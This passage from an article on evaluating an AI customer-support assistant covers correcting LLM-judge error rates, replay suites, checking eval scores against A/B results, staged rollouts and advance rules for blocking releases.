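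Suppose the final test shows that the handover judge catches 90% of real failures and clears 80% of good sessions. It then grades 1,000 random sessions and reports that 30% fail. That figure includes false alarms and omits the failures it missed. If f is the true failure rate,

0.30 = 0.90f + 0.20(1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

About 143 of the 1,000 sessions actually failed, and the judge flagged 129 of them. It also flagged 171 of the 857 good sessions, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

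Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for error in the two rates as well as in the sample. The table applies this method to three ways of using expert time on the handover problem, except that the last row uses a standard interval.

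| Use of expert labels | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 failing and 50 good sessions, to correct the judge | 0% to 26% |
| 100 failing and 100 good sessions, to correct the judge | 2% to 24% |
| 200 random sessions, graded directly without the judge | 10% to 20% |

If the team only wants to know the failure rate once, the expert should grade 200 random sessions. Lee and colleagues reached the same conclusion for all seven automated judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, although on an easier benchmark a judge with correction did better than people alone. The automated judge is useful because it can grade every new version overnight and pick out sessions for people to read.

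Reusing the correction for a new version is risky. Suppose the new version writes more clearly, so the judge clears 90% of its good sessions instead of 80%, but it still fails to hand over at the same rate as before. The judge would report 21% failures, and the old correction would turn that into 2%. The team would think failures had fallen from 14% to 2% when the true rate had not changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which using a shared correction for two models gave a confident but wrong answer about which was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each version, at least until the team knows they are stable.

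An impossible result is another warning, such as the failure rate of −7% that the formula would give if the handover judge reported 15% failures. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were below zero because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels.

### Replaying real work and reading new sessions

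The team can now store sessions with known failures, along with the orders and account details the assistant saw at the time, and run every new version on them. Descript, which makes video and audio editing software, has built a suite like this. Its agent changes a user's project, so the right action depends on what the project already contains. Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026) describes how Descript replays tasks from real user projects and grades the results with rubrics. Within six hours of a model change, its engineers have figures for quality, cost, speed, errors and token use. Descript now also uses signs of user dissatisfaction as a source of new material for the suite.

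Users don't report every failure, so hamel.dev recommends including some random sessions in every batch. It suggests reading 10 to 20 sessions a week and at least 100 every two to four weeks, with an extra review after an incident or a major change. The team adds a test for any new kind of failure to the suite, and runs an expensive test less often once every version passes it.

### Checking whether the suite predicts live results

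The resulting suite matches the head of support's judgement, which may still be a poor guide to what helps customers. To test that, the team can keep the kind of record Schultzberg recommends, listing how much each release changes the suite's score and a live result from an A/B test. For the support assistant, the live result could be the share of customers who don't need to contact support again within seven days. The correlation between the two sets of changes measures the suite's predictive validity for the kind of changes this team makes.

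It takes many releases to measure that correlation well. The table shows the 95% interval when the observed correlation is 0.5.

| Releases | 95% interval | Time at one release a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.10 to 0.83 | 1 year |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 | About 2 years |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | About 4 years |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | About 8 years |

After a year, the suite could be an excellent guide or worthless. The team can find out which sooner by including every version that reaches an A/B test, whether or not it ships.

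Noisy A/B tests and range restriction can make the suite look worse than it is. If half the variation in the live results is noise, a true correlation of 0.71 between suite scores and live results will show up as about 0.5. The correlation also falls if the team runs A/B tests only on versions with high scores, so the team could occasionally test a version with a slightly lower score on a little traffic, as long as the possible harm is small. The suite also has to keep a fixed core of tasks, or scores from different years won't be comparable.

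The same record should include what testers thought before each release. After a few years, the team would know how often the head of support's unease came before a real problem. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o gave no comparable figure.

Replaying past faults gives a quicker, though narrower, check. After the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, Anthropic ran its automatic code reviewer on the changes that had caused it. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. Wu told Willison that when a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the reviewer's evaluation suite so that later versions catch it.

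### Releasing in stages

Some faults will get past the suite and the testers, so the team should release each new version gradually to limit how many customers are affected. Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 sessions a day. Staff first spend several days using the exact version that the public will get. The team then sends 1% of sessions to it, then 10% as part of an A/B test, and finally all of them. If the new version breaks half its sessions and the team notices after a day, about 100 sessions break at the 1% stage, compared with 10,000 in a full release.

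A small rollout stage is weak evidence about rare faults. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has only a 13% chance of appearing during a week at 1% of traffic. Over two weeks at 10%, the chance is 94%, but someone still has to notice the fault.

After their faulty releases, OpenAI and Anthropic announced changes that add stages of this kind. For some updates, OpenAI plans an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch. Volunteers are probably keener than most users, so this phase is better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. Anthropic promised waiting periods and gradual releases, and built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It also added guidance to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads, so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model.

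### Deciding in advance what happens in a conflict

Once the results are in, anyone who wants to ship can find a reason to trust the favourable ones. The team can make this harder by agreeing beforehand who may block a release and what would lift the block. The rules for the support assistant might be as follows.

| Conflict | Default | What lifts the block |
|---|---|---|
| A release-blocking test gets worse, but testers like the new version | Don't ship | An expert finds that the grader was wrong, and a corrected grader shows no loss on either version's stored replies |
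| The suite and A/B test look good, but the head of support is uneasy | Hold for up to five working days | A blind comparison rules out a clear preference for the old version |
| The main live result improves, but one kind of complaint rises | Stay at the current stage | Reading the complaints shows that they have another cause, or the team fixes the fault |

The second rule lets the head of support block a new version because of a feeling, but a test can lift the block. The head of support doesn't have to name the fault, but should point to the sessions that caused the unease. The team then collects 200 pairs of replies to similar requests, one from each version, and reviewers choose the better reply in each pair without knowing which version wrote it. The team lifts the block if the 95% interval for how often reviewers prefer the old version doesn't extend above 60%. If the reviewers have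 no real preference, the new version has about an 80% chance of passing. If it fails, the 200 pairs should help the team find what is wrong.

OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence alone is broader than this rule. The company also plans to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Its announcement doesn't say who makes that decision or what evidence would lift a block, so an outsider can't tell how the promise would have worked for GPT-4o. Anthropic has at least made one person responsible for approving changes to Claude Code's system prompt.

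A rule for blocking releases needs a time limit as well as a named owner. Without the limit, a cautious owner could hold back good versions for weeks, and nobody would record the benefit customers missed.

### What the method costs and what it misses

Building these tests mainly takes expert time. Reading the first 100 sessions takes about a day at five minutes each, and the regular reviews that hamel.dev recommends take three to six hours a week. Labelling 150 examples for one judge takes another day at three minutes each, and improving the judge or measuring it again for a new version takes more time. Companies can rarely hand this work to junior staff, because labelling well requires a good understanding of customers.

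Running the judge costs little by comparison. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, 1,000 comparisons cost $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $0.04 with Jev, a typed decision model. The cheaper kind of judge loses some accuracy, since all eight decision models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. But it is cheap enough to run each comparison in both orders, which removes the bias from answer order.

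A team that reads 100 sessions can still miss rare failures, just as a tester working by hand can. Targeted searches find more examples, but mostly of failures the team already knows to look for. A judge trained on easy examples may also do better in its final test than it does on subtle ones.

Privacy concerns can prevent a team from reading some sessions. hamel.dev suggests asking some customers for permission to read their sessions, or working with experts who already have access, and using invented sessions only as a last resort. The customers who agree may have less sensitive problems than those who refuse.

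The head of support would miss other failures even after reading every stored session. A customer may thank the assistant for wrong advice about a warranty and discover the mistake a year later. Another may dislike talking to software so much that they never open the chat. To find these problems, the team also has to follow up with some customers later and talk to people who stopped using the service.
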